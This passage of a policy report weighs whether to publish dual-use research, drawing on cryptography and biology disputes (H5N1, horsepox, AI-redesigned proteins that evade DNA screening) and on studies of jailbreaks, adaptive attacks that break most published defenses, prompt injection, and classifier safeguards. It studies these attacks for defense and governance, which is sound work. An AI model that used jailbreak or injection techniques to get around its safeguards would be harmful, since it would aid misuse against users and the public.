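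Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the result in June, which gave them weeks to check it before publication. It also gave advance copies of the paper to the US government and industry partners. On July 28 it published the paper, along with code that worked only against the test version. The next day the designers withdrew HAWK, which NIST then marked as withdrawn. They could have repaired it by doubling its parameters, but that would have removed its main attraction, efficiency.

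Publishing in full was an easy choice because nobody had deployed HAWK. The competition existed to find such weaknesses before people relied on the winners, and anyone could check the attack by running the code. Anthropic acknowledged that researchers still need to decide what to do if a model breaks a system already in use. Attacks on AI models rarely resemble the HAWK case, because the models under attack often have millions of users by the time researchers study them.

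HAWK also suggests that mathematical attacks may now be harder to keep secret than differential cryptanalysis was. Daniël van Gent and Ludo Pulles had already published most of what the attack needed, and Van Gent thought only one modest step was missing. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) reports that a human reached similar results later the same week. If that person had heard about Anthropic's result, this is weak evidence of independent rediscovery. Still, another group with a comparable model could have repeated the search at about the same cost.

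### Who decides, and how often they are right

Defense agencies had conflicting interests in these disputes. The Office of Naval Research funded RSA and allowed open publication, while the NSA, which had not funded the work, saw it as a threat to its code breaking. Inman then asked the head of the Navy office to coordinate future cryptography grants with the NSA. Within the NSA, the staff who protected American communications were more willing to let the voice scrambler become public than the staff who collected foreign signals.

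For AI research, which office reviews a paper may therefore matter more than whether a defense budget paid for it. An office that plans to use attacks will tend to overvalue secrecy if it is the only reviewer. Civilian members, like those on the equities board, can argue for the people who would benefit from a repair if the agency has to disclose the flaw to those members.

These episodes cannot show how often agencies make the right choice. People know about the Davida order because Davida protested, and about EternalBlue because someone leaked it. If an agency keeps a flaw secret for ten years, gains useful intelligence and never loses control of it, the public will probably never hear about it. The public also won't hear about a flaw that a foreign spy quietly used while the agency kept it secret.

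The available counts do not solve this problem. The government reported that it disclosed 39 flaws through the equities process in 2023, but not how many it kept, so outsiders cannot calculate what share it disclosed. The NSA raised concerns about two of 46 cryptography papers, or about 4%, but authors chose whether to submit their papers, so these were not a random sample. Even if they had been, the true share could plausibly have been anywhere from under 1% to about 15%. A useful estimate would need a record of every flaw considered, how long the agency kept it, what the agency gained, and whether anyone else found or stole it, and even the agencies have only part of this information.

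## Publication disputes in biology

Biologists have argued over dangerous papers since at least 2001, mostly in public, so their decisions are easier to examine than those of intelligence agencies. Civilian agencies and companies paid for most of the work, so these disputes help show how much of the problem exists without a defense sponsor.

### Four papers

| Paper | Who paid | Who reviewed the security risk | What the researchers withheld | What happened next |
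|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mousepox (2001) | An Australian government pest-control program | No formal board | Nothing | A US-funded team made a deadlier version to test defenses |
| 1918 flu (2005) | US government agencies | A federal advisory board | Nothing | Researchers used the virus to test vaccines and drugs |
| Botulinum toxin (2013) | The state of California | The journal and federal agencies | The genetic sequence | Other laboratories found that an existing antitoxin worked |
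| Horsepox (2018) | Tonix, a US drug company | The journal's own committee | Very little | Tonix went on developing a vaccine from the virus |

The mousepox result was an accident. Ronald Jackson, Ian Ramshaw and colleagues in Canberra wanted a virus that would make mice, a serious pest on Australian farms, infertile. Their altered virus instead killed mice that were naturally resistant to mousepox, and even some vaccinated ones. Mousepox does not infect people, but it is related to smallpox, and readers worried that the same change could help smallpox overcome a vaccine. A board that screened proposals for dangerous aims would probably have approved the project. AI researchers can also discover a working attack by accident while studying why models fail.

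The Armed Forces Institute of Pathology, then part of the Defense Department, worked out much of the 1918 flu virus's genetic sequence from preserved tissue. A team led by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) used the sequence to re-create the virus, which had killed tens of millions of people. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts that advises the US government, reviewed the work shortly before publication and unanimously supported releasing it. The technologists Ray Kurzweil and Bill Joy called the publication of the genome "extremely foolish" in the New York Times. Researchers later showed that the 2009 pandemic flu vaccine protected mice against the 1918 virus, a test that required the rebuilt strain.

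Jason Barash and Stephen Arnon of California's health department withheld the sequence of an apparently new botulinum toxin because they believed that no antitoxin worked against it. They planned to release the sequence once a treatment existed. By 2015 other laboratories had studied the strain and found that the toxin was a hybrid of known types and that an existing antitoxin could neutralize it. The delay was therefore based on a mistake, and withholding the sequence had made the mistake harder for outsiders to notice.

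The horsepox paper faced the least government review. David Evans and Ryan Noyce at the University of Alberta rebuilt the virus, which may be extinct in nature, from DNA they ordered by mail for about $100,000. Critics said the paper would help someone re-create smallpox, a close relative. Evans replied that scientists already knew this was possible and that governments would not take the threat seriously until somebody had done it. US reviews of dangerous biology depended on federal grants and a short list of agents, so they did not cover a privately funded Canadian study of a virus not on the list. The journal PLOS ONE decided whether to publish, and its committee judged that the benefits outweighed the risks.

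### The H5N1 experiments

The largest dispute began in 2011, when two teams funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) altered H5N1 bird flu to spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Ron Fouchier led one team at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. H5N1 rarely passed from person to person, but it had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it.

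Fouchier sent his paper to Science and Kawaoka sent his to Nature. NIH had approved the grants without a special security review of the experiments, and asked the NSABB for advice only after the manuscripts were written. The board had never recommended withholding results. In December 2011 it announced a unanimous recommendation that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the details that would let others repeat the work. Scientists and health officials with a legitimate need would get the full papers.

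The board could only advise, but the journals took the recommendation seriously and asked the government to explain how qualified scientists would get the details. No system for this existed, so officials would have had to decide who qualified in dozens of countries, who would check them, and how to stop recipients from passing the papers on. Withholding the details would also have raised questions under export law, which exempts research that scientists are free to publish.

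In January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, agreed to stop this type of experiment for 60 days while governments and scientists discussed the risks. The pause lasted a year. It applied to new experiments, so it did not settle what to do with the two finished papers.

The World Health Organization (WHO) held a meeting of 22 flu experts, officials and journal editors in February. Most of them favored publishing both papers in full after a delay, partly because they saw no practical way to run a system of restricted access. At the end of March the NSABB met again to consider revised manuscripts. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and by 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. Nature published Kawaoka's paper in May and Science published Fouchier's in June.

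The board gave several reasons for its reversal. Fouchier had clarified that ferrets infected through the air had not died, so his virus was less dangerous than early accounts suggested. The board also concluded that the revised papers would not immediately enable misuse, and it heard new evidence that knowing the mutations could help health officials watch for them in nature. One of the dissenters, the epidemiologist Michael Osterholm, complained that officials had arranged the meeting to produce the result they wanted.

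The lack of a system for restricted access also mattered, because by March nobody could carry out the compromise the board had chosen in December. Members who still preferred that compromise had to choose between full publication and none. The second vote is therefore weak evidence that the board considered full publication the best of the three options.

### Arguments for and against publishing

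Supporters of publication thought surveillance was the main benefit. If a wild virus acquired some of the same mutations, officials could cull infected poultry and prepare vaccines earlier. Some of the mutations were already present in wild viruses. Supporters also warned that countries that supplied virus samples would object if Western governments kept the results from them, and might stop sending samples. Fouchier had already described his work at a conference in Malta, and many reviewers and officials had seen drafts, so redaction might not have kept much secret.

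Opponents doubted that surveillance worked well enough. Many countries sequenced few bird flu samples, and often finished too late to act on the results. The list of mutations was also incomplete, because a wild virus could become transmissible in some other way. Opponents weighed these uncertain benefits against the risk of a pandemic that could kill millions. They worried about accidents as much as terrorism, because publication would encourage more laboratories to make similar viruses, and some of those laboratories would be less careful.

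Nobody has publicly reported any misuse or accident traceable to the two papers. That is reassuring but does not settle the argument, because opponents feared a very rare event. Surveillance has become more useful since 2012 as sequencing has become cheaper, and scientists who follow bird flu outbreaks now routinely check for mutations linked to spread among mammals. They might have learned about many of those mutations from other work, so it is hard to say how much the two papers helped.

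The near-simultaneous results also do not prove independent rediscovery, because the two teams used different methods, had the same funder and were working on a question that NIH had made a priority. If the funder had declined both projects, it could have delayed the discovery by longer than the existence of two teams suggests.

### The Dutch export license

Dutch officials separately told Fouchier that he needed a license to send his manuscript to Science in the United States, because doing so would export controlled technology. European Union export rules cover H5N1 and the information needed to produce it, but exempt basic research and anything already in the public domain. Fouchier first said he would publish without permission because he considered the work basic research. He then applied under protest, and the government granted the license in April 2012.

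Erasmus Medical Center went to court to establish that Ron Fouchier had never needed an export license to publish his research on the H5N1 bird flu virus. A district court in Haarlem ruled for the government in September 2013. The export rules exempted basic scientific research and information in the public domain, but the court read these exemptions narrowly because the rules exist to stop the spread of weapons. It held that the work was not basic research, because making the virus transmissible through the air was a practical goal, and that a paper does not count as basic research merely because a scientific journal publishes it. It also rejected the public domain argument, because the team had made its own choices in combining known methods and had obtained a new result.

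An appeals court set the ruling aside in 2015 on procedural grounds, without deciding whether the exemption for basic research applied, so European researchers still have no firm answer. Under the district court's reading, much research on attacking AI would not count as basic, because its immediate aim is often to make a particular system fail. However, the exemption matters only for technology on the control list, which included H5N1 but probably doesn't cover ordinary jailbreaks.

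The Dutch government could apply export law even though it had not funded the experiments, so the law could cover work that a funding rule would miss. But the government applied it very late, when the results already existed and other scientists had heard about them.

### US rules from 2012 to 2025

The US government published its first policy on "dual-use research of concern" in March 2012, in the same week that the NSABB reversed its advice. Dual-use research has legitimate purposes but could also help someone do harm. The policy required federal agencies to review projects that involved both one of 15 dangerous agents and toxins and one of seven types of experiment, such as making a pathogen more transmissible. A second policy, in 2014, required universities to find and review such projects themselves.

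In October 2014 the government paused new funding for certain experiments on flu and on the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. It lifted the pause in 2017, when the health department began using a panel to review proposals that might create dangerous pandemic pathogens. Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, reported that critics complained the panel reviewed only a handful of experiments and allowed almost all of them. The critics also argued that the panel should have reviewed coronavirus work in Wuhan, but NIH maintained that those experiments did not meet the definition of research requiring the panel's review.

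The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) merged these policies and expanded their scope. Its first category covered a longer list of agents and nine experimental outcomes, and the university and the funding agency reviewed this research. The second covered research that might create or enhance a pathogen with pandemic potential, and required a further review at department level. Researchers in either category had to agree on a plan for reducing the risks, including those of communicating the results. According to Biosafety Now's *New USG DURC policy*, a critical commentary, the options for communication included adding context, redacting key data, sharing the results with a limited group, and not releasing them.

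The 2024 policy moved the publication decision to the start of a project. A university would have to plan for sensitive results before the experiment began, whereas Fouchier's reviewers had to judge a finished manuscript that many people had seen. A plan could still miss a surprise like the mousepox virus, so researchers also had to stop and report if their work moved into either category.

The policy was due to take effect on May 6, 2025. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292 the day before, giving the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the policy. The order also suspended federal funding for work that might be "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning experiments that make a biological agent more harmful. The replacement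 arrived more than ten months after the 120-day deadline.

### The 2026 policy

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (July 20, 2026) drops the list of agents and bans federal funding for research that both could cause serious harm to society and seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes, such as greater transmissibility, resistance to treatment, or the return of an extinct agent. Under the policy's definition, that harm could include an information hazard, so officials may consider what others would learn from the results as well as what could escape from the laboratory.

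Projects that might meet these conditions go to a single independent board. The board has 90 days to advise, or 30 if agency heads request an expedited review for an emergency or for work "critical to national security". The policy covers every federal agency that supports the life sciences, with no general exemption for defense agencies. It therefore treats biodefense projects much like civilian ones, apart from the possibility of a faster review.

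The policy has few rules about papers. If a journal asks, researchers must describe their precautions and the status of their review. The government suggests that journals consider stricter review of risky manuscripts, but does not require it. ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a summary from the health department's preparedness office, states that the policy is not meant to impede publication of basic or applied research. A funding ban can still limit what scientists publish, because they will have no results to report from experiments they lack the money to run.

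Privately funded research remains the main gap in oversight. Universities that receive federal life-science funds must report risky projects funded by others, but the 2026 ban does not stop those projects, and officials have left private research to possible later legislation. A company could still sponsor a future horsepox project at an institution outside the federal system.

The policy also leaves most computational work unrestricted. Researchers may build software that designs new biological agents unless a foreign entity of concern is involved, but they need review if their proposal includes producing a designed agent that could be dangerous. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) noted that the government chose to monitor AI in biology instead of banning its use in hazardous projects.

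Some supporters of tighter control dislike the new rules. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long argued for stricter oversight, told reporters that the rules could prove too loose or too strict in practice, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site. It also reported that 40 projects suspended in 2025 would stay suspended, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The immunologist Gigi Gronvall thought the policy would discourage infectious disease research in general. Without a list, federally funded work on a virus like horsepox no longer escapes review just because the virus is unlisted, but many more scientists are unsure whether the rules apply to them.

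That uncertainty continued into late 2026. Agencies had until mid-November to issue guidance to universities, and until mid-January 2027 to put the rules into their awards. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of regulatory changes with entries up to November 16, still described the flagged NIH research as paused until NIH set its own requirements.

### Gated access for AI-designed proteins

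The NSABB's 2011 compromise became practical in a later case involving both biology and AI. Companies that make DNA to order screen requests, mainly by comparing them with the sequences of known toxins and pathogens. In *The Paraphrase Project* (2025), Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues tested whether free AI tools could redesign dangerous proteins so that the screening software no longer recognized their sequences. The redesigns existed only on computers, and the team estimated which ones were likely to keep their function. The software missed many of the redesigns.

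The team, led from Microsoft, followed software security practice. It began the project in late 2023 and worked confidentially for ten months with the makers of four screening tools and others. It waited to publish until companies had widely adopted improved versions of the tools, which caught about 97% of the redesigns that seemed most likely to work. Science published the paper in October 2025.

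Because a patch missed 3%, there was still a reason not to make the data public. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, by its chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz, describes a consultation with government agencies, biosecurity organizations and policy experts. Some wanted everything published so that other researchers could repeat the work, while others wanted restraint. The authors published the main findings and gave the sensitive data and code to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit based in Geneva.

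Researchers who want the material must tell IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they plan to do. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request. The material is divided into tiers, from low-risk summaries to the most sensitive software. Successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a promise not to disclose the material. IBBIS can release material publicly if the risk falls, and another organization can take over if IBBIS closes. Microsoft gave the nonprofit an endowment to keep the service running.

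These terms settle most of the questions that officials could not answer in 2012. A named organization holds the data, a committee decides who qualifies, and someone has paid for the upkeep. The community of users is also smaller than the one for bird flu, which included health officials and laboratories worldwide. But the terms rely on a signed promise rather than a technical barrier, so one careless or dishonest recipient could release the data permanently. A cautious committee could also turn away capable researchers who lack a well-known employer.

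The arrangement has supported at least one further study. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler et al., July 2026) tested whether the improved software could still recognize the redesigned proteins when someone split an order into short fragments. Two of the four tools did so reliably without further changes, and newer versions of the other two improved. The researchers warned that the approach will fail if AI learns to design working proteins that barely resemble natural ones. They again left the supporting data with IBBIS. Much of the original team took part, so the study does not show how well the arrangement serves outsiders.

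Defense and intelligence money supported protective work. BBN Technologies, a defense contractor whose staff took part in both studies, had developed its screening tool in a program run by the US intelligence community's research agency. Private companies now use tools from that program, which would be less likely if the sponsor had kept the tools secret.

Others want to extend gated access to the AI tools themselves. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) proposes tiers of access based on how risky a tool is. These tiers are harder to apply to tools that people can already download, such as the ones used in the protein study.

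Like the research rules, the DNA screening rules apply only to federally funded work. NIH guidance from November 2026 will require grant recipients to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that follow the national screening policy by July 2027. This requirement would probably miss someone planning an attack, who is unlikely to be using an NIH grant. In *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, calls on Congress to cover other buyers.

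### How well the comparison fits AI

A dangerous pathogen cannot be patched like software, because scientists need months at best to develop a vaccine and health workers then have to reach billions of people. But few people can make a live virus from a published paper. They need equipment, materials and practical skills that a methods section doesn't teach, and they may need DNA from a company that screens its orders. Publication therefore makes a fairly small group more capable, but the worst outcome is a pandemic.

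A company that hosts an AI model can update it for all users within days, but anyone can copy a jailbreak prompt and use it at once, with no laboratory and little skill. Far more people could carry out such an attack than could misuse biology research, though each would usually do less harm.

The difference in harm depends on what the model can do. If a universal jailbreak gets a model to give expert help with biological weapons, the possible harm is again a pandemic, and the jailbreak may supply some of the knowledge whose scarcity used to limit the number of attackers. The attacker would still need a laboratory, but biology's stricter standards would be more appropriate for such a jailbreak than for one that produces insults.

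Open-weight models combine the difficult features of both cases. As with pathogens, no one can fix them all centrally, and an attack on them can spread as easily as a text message. No company stands between the attacker and the model, as a DNA supplier or hosting company would in other cases. Attacks on open-weight models might therefore seem to deserve the most secrecy.

The person running a downloaded copy of an AI model may be the attacker or the victim. Someone who wants forbidden answers from their own copy can often remove its safety training by training it further, so a published jailbreak adds little to what they can already do. The danger is greater when a hospital or bank runs an open-weight model and an outsider sends it text designed to make it misbehave. These operators can add filters or switch to a newer version, but they first have to learn about the attack, and nobody has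 a complete list of the operators.

Gated access worked for the protein study because a few toolmakers could protect most customers. It could also work for an attack on a few hosted models, whose developers are easy to identify. For a widely used open-weight model, it would leave out many of the people who need the warning. A public notice describing the weakness and the available protections would reach more of them, while an organization like IBBIS held the working attack. An independent holder would also be useful for defense-funded work, because the agency that might want to use an attack would not decide which defenders could see it.

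## Experiments on whether AI attacks last and can be fixed

Publishing an attack on an AI system does the most harm when the attack keeps working, gives attackers something useful and has no fix. Researchers have tested each condition, mainly with jailbreaks. AI companies, universities, a nonprofit and a British government institute ran most of the recent experiments, so a rule for defense-funded research would probably not have covered them.

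### Do attacks work on other models?

An attack transfers if it also works on models it was not designed for. Early studies found that some jailbreaks transferred. Robey (2024) tabulated how often jailbreaks that succeeded on one model also succeeded on others in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*. The thesis also describes an automated method that found a jailbreak for a single request in 34 seconds on average, for about $0.03. The models tested are long out of date, and a jailbreak for a single request is much easier to find than a universal one.

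In *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), Timm, Struppek and colleagues tested newer models for the research nonprofit FAR.AI. They collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from papers, code repositories and online forums, and combined them in new ways. They reworded public prompts because they expected exact copies to work less well, since companies patch widely circulated attacks. They called a combination universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five areas, such as biological weapons or hacking.

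| Model, July 2026 | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 combinations chosen by an expert | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

Some techniques raised the success rate on both of the weaker models in every area, while others helped only in some cases. A new version of a model did not always remove old weaknesses. The expert's combinations included ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but in the other four areas Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3, or more.

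The idea behind a published attack can therefore stay useful longer than its prompts, and redacting the prompts leaves that idea in print. Skill still matters a great deal, since 77% of the expert's combinations were universal on Grok 4.5, compared with about 6% of the random ones.

### Twelve defenses tested again

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 existing defenses against attacks adapted to each one. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Most of the original evaluations had reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses.

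Some of the defenses were meant to stop jailbreaks, and others to stop prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that a model reads, such as an email, to make the model act against its user. One of the prompt injection defenses had let through 2% of a fixed set of attacks but let through 96% of the adapted ones. The most resistant of four filters still failed 71% of the time.

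The original tests were misleading because they mostly used lists of old attacks, or general automated attacks run with little computing power. A developer who trains a defense on known attacks and then tests it on similar ones can get an excellent score even if the defense doesn't stop new ones. Researchers defending image classifiers made the same mistake years earlier.

This is some of the best evidence for open attack research. Someone who had read only the original papers would have had good reason to trust the defenses, and might have relied on one to protect a model with access to private email. Outsiders could test most of the defenses because the developers had published how they worked, and users could learn about the failures because the outsiders published their results.

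Keeping a defense's design secret helped only a little. One defense depended partly on a hidden instruction. The adapted attack beat it 95% of the time with full knowledge of the design and 76% of the time without that knowledge.

Nasr and colleagues published their methods as well as their success rates, though the success rates alone would have been enough to warn users. They argued that without strong public tests, people would keep building defenses that only appear to work. Gated access could give established laboratories such tests, but it might not reach a student designing a new defense.

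The study gave attackers ample computing power and did not measure how little would have been enough. A defense that fails against a determined attacker can still stop a casual one, and Nasr and colleagues consider filters useful for that purpose. They also held a contest with more than 500 people. On a selected set of defenses and tasks, the participants together succeeded every time, while an automated search succeeded 69% of the time. This compares a crowd with one program, so it doesn't show that a typical person would do better.

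### Blocking a family of attacks

*Rapid Response* (2024) tested whether a developer can block a family of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. The researchers trained a filter on the examples and on variations generated from them. The filter greatly reduced the success rate of jailbreaks, including types unlike the examples, with only a modest increase in refusals of harmless requests. A developer needs examples to train such a filter, but can get them from a private report as well as from a published paper.

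Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes filters that screen a model's inputs and outputs. Anthropic wrote a list of principles defining allowed and forbidden content, used its Claude model to generate examples of each, and trained the filters on them. If someone finds a new kind of attack, the company can revise the principles and retrain the filters. It built another classifier after a report from Amazon in June 2026.

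In an automated test with 10,000 jailbreak prompts, the filters cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. They increased computing costs by 23.7% and refusals of ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points, though the change in refusals was too small to distinguish from chance in a sample of 5,000 conversations. But attackers can try more than once, and if each attempt had an independent 4.4% chance of success, 16 attempts would give them about an even chance of succeeding at least once.

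Anthropic then invited the public to attack a demonstration version for a week in February 2025. The 339 participants who got an answer to at least the first of eight forbidden questions spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days, but four people did on the sixth and seventh days, one of them with a clearly universal jailbreak. Anthropic left the filters unchanged all week, but in a real product it could update them as it learned of new attacks.

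Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found two more kinds of attack that evaded the 2025 design and built a new system to stop them. It first checks every exchange using signals from inside the model, which takes little computing power, and sends only the suspicious ones to a filter that needs more. Its computing overhead was 3.5% of the older design's. It flagged 0.05% of real user requests for refusal, while the researchers' own version of the older design refused 0.073%.

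The gain in security is less certain than the savings. In about 1,700 hours, testers made 198,000 attempts on the new system and found one serious weakness. They had found 13 in 695,000 attempts on the older design. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would turn up 3.7 weaknesses on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. No tester found a jailbreak that got detailed answers to all the forbidden questions. Experts working outside the reward program found universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version, although they needed automated tools and a lot of effort.

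These experiments support private reporting more directly than they support publication. Anthropic learned about weaknesses by paying people to find them, and fixed several without waiting for a paper. Companies also have fewer reasons to delay a fix when filters cost little to run and refuse few harmless requests.

### The time an expert needs

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has measured how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, they needed 10 minutes for one model and more than seven hours for another released six months later. Both tests involved requests for help with biological misuse. At the time of the report, the institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested.

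The attack that succeeded quickly used a publicly known weakness, while the slower one required a new jailbreak. The comparison shows how much a published attack can help attackers when a company has not defended against it. It doesn't isolate the effect of publication, because the second model also had stronger safeguards.

Seven hours is far shorter than the years that many software flaws in RAND's data stayed unknown to the public. A jailbreaker also doesn't need to rediscover the withheld jailbreak, since any working one will do. Withholding a jailbreak paper may therefore delay experts by only a few hours. It matters more for novices, whom the institute expects to take far longer to develop a comparable attack.

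The institute found almost no relationship between a model's ability and its resistance to attack. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about this testing, the institute's Xander Davies attributed the improvement in safeguards to targeted investment by companies. He said one model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse, the area where companies have invested most. The same model can be much easier to jailbreak for other kinds of harm.

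### Weaknesses that remained after publication

In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated attack that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. In May, Anthropic researchers could still use it against the company's latest deployed filter. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang et al., 2026) reports that the attack got 92% to 100% of 25 harmful biology prompts past the filter, depending on the model.

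Three months after the attack became public, even a company that invests heavily in safeguards had therefore not fully fixed the weakness. An outside attacker would have to send many queries without having an account closed, which the company's own staff do not have to worry about. Fable 5's clean result in July does not show that Anthropic had fixed the weakness, because Timm and colleagues excluded attacks that adapt to a live model's responses.

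Publication also failed to get some other companies to fix their systems. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement of its results, states that every weakness it found belonged to a known class of attack for which other developers already used publicly described defenses. Yet Grok and Gemini were still easy to break. FAR.AI hopes that public rankings will create the pressure that papers alone did not. Disclosure has had a similar effect on software vendors, but it will take repeated tests to see whether AI companies respond in the same way.

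### Models that anyone can download

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can leave out these filters and remove the model's trained refusals, in some cases by changing its internal workings directly. The UK AI Security Institute found that attacks succeeded about as quickly against open-weight models as against the less well-defended hosted ones.

Open-weight models are accessible enough that, for FAR.AI's test, Timm and colleagues used a jailbroken one, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, to help write the harmful requests. They also used open-weight models to rate the requests because hosted models often refused.

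Even with such models available, the best hosted ones may still be worth jailbreaking, because open models trail the leading proprietary ones by four to eight months, according to the institute. Strong safeguards can delay misuse during that gap and give governments and companies time to prepare.

Developers might make open-weight models safer by leaving harmful material out of the training data, so that a jailbreak has less dangerous knowledge to extract. The institute described early evidence for this approach but was unsure how precisely it would work in practice. Developers also have to do this before release, so an attack published later can only help them improve the next model.

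### Is the jailbroken answer any good?

A jailbreak can get past a model's safeguards and still produce a useless answer. This is hard to check for weapons instructions, because grading them takes expertise and following them is dangerous.

Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, used harmless questions with known answers instead. They instructed or trained models to refuse questions about mathematics or biology, then tried to overcome the refusals with eight jailbreaks. For one model that they could not retrain, they reworded arithmetic problems to involve bombs, which triggered its existing safeguards. They defined the jailbreak tax as the share of a model's original accuracy that it loses:

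tax = (original accuracy − accuracy when jailbroken) / original accuracy

The tax is the percentage drop from a model's original accuracy to its accuracy under a jailbreak, which counts only the questions the jailbroken model answered. A model that falls from 80% to 40% has a tax of 50%. The measured tax ranged from very little to 92%, even among jailbreaks that were about equally good at overcoming refusals. A paper that reports only how often a model complied can therefore greatly exaggerate what an attacker gains.

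Jailbreaks reduce the accuracy of more capable models less. Cunningham and colleagues found that one attack cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74.2% to 32.3%, and another cut it to 49%. Zhu and colleagues later tested 28 jailbreaks, most of them from people who had attacked real safeguards, on five sets of biology questions. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, while the larger Opus 4.6 lost only 7.7% when it could reason at length. The automated attack that beat Anthropic's filters reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by only 2%.

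Jailbreaks reduced performance more on questions that needed more reasoning. In a preliminary test on a multi-step biology task, they reduced the performance of one version of Opus 4.6 by 40% on average. Current filters also stopped most of the 28 jailbreaks, so the low average loss does not mean that attackers could use all of them. For each jailbreak and question set, Zhu and colleagues tried ten ways of asking and reported the best result. An attacker without an answer key could not easily tell which way was best.

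If the tax keeps falling, a published jailbreak could get better answers from later models, provided it still got past their safeguards. Developers who judge the attack by the poor answers it gets today could underestimate how useful it will be in a year.

The UK AI Security Institute found that non-experts who used advanced models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory plan for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. This result measures how much the models helped, not how much a jailbreak paper would. None of these experiments compared people who had read a particular paper with similar people who had not. Researchers could run that trial safely by using arithmetic problems that a model is set up to refuse.

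### Too many jailbreak papers?

In a 2025 essay for ICLR Blogposts, a series connected with a leading machine learning conference, Javier Rando argued that most new jailbreak papers add little. Many vary a known method, such as role-play, and report a success rate a few points higher. Researchers still test defenses with an early automated attack instead of its slightly improved successors, which suggests the improvements were not very useful. Rando wants researchers to look for new kinds of weakness or to break defenses that others claim are robust.

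The essay also records replies that minor papers can train newcomers and build knowledge that leads to a larger discovery, that researchers are poor judges of the importance of their own work, and that systems may be getting safer. Rando agrees that systems are more robust in practice, but attributes this more to complex closed systems than to a solution to the underlying problem, and notes that outsiders find closed systems harder to evaluate.

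A stronger reply is that the field needs repeated tests to measure progress. The institute could compare 10 minutes with seven hours only because its testers attacked a second model after breaking the first. FAR.AI's rankings also use mostly familiar techniques, and they are useful because they apply the same test to several companies. Old attacks remain useful as a minimum standard, although Nasr and colleagues showed that passing a fixed test is poor evidence of security against new attacks.

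This is a good argument for repeating tests, but repeating them doesn't require a new public attack each time. FAR.AI published its scores and general categories and sent the full transcripts only to the affected companies. Nasr and colleagues did the kind of work Rando recommends by adapting existing ideas to defenses that people trusted.

A minor variation on a known attack should give attackers and defenders little new, unless it comes with code that is much easier to use. Otherwise, restricting or funding such papers would achieve little. A defense agency could apply Rando's standard when it chooses proposals, and pay for independent tests of defenses that its own forces plan to use. That would lead to fewer low-value attack papers without giving the agency a veto over what researchers publish.

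### From test scores to real attackers

Success rates from different laboratories are hard to compare. FAR.AI called a jailbreak universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the requests in one area, while Anthropic's demonstration required detailed answers to all eight questions. A jailbreak could pass the first test and fail the second even if the models were equally secure.

Timm and colleagues compared their automatic graders with human judgments and found that the graders had missed 23.6% of successful jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 2.3% of failures as successes. Their counts of universal jailbreaks are therefore more likely to be too low than too high. The human judges were experts in jailbreaking but not in weapons, so they could assess whether an answer was specific and relevant, but not whether it would work.

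Participants in Anthropic's demonstration learned from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough. Someone trying to build a weapon would have to follow the instructions to find out, which takes much more time and skill. Real attackers also risk being noticed and losing access before they find a working jailbreak. But they have no contest deadline and can share their successes with one another.

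FAR.AI's $58 is the average cost of running its own toolkit until it finds a jailbreak. An attacker would first have to build a similar toolkit, though someone who found a finished jailbreak online would pay almost nothing. If one company repairs a published weakness and another doesn't, attackers can also switch to the second company's model, so the success rate on the best-defended model is a poor measure of how much misuse the repair prevents.

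## Publishing interpretability findings and work on evading oversight

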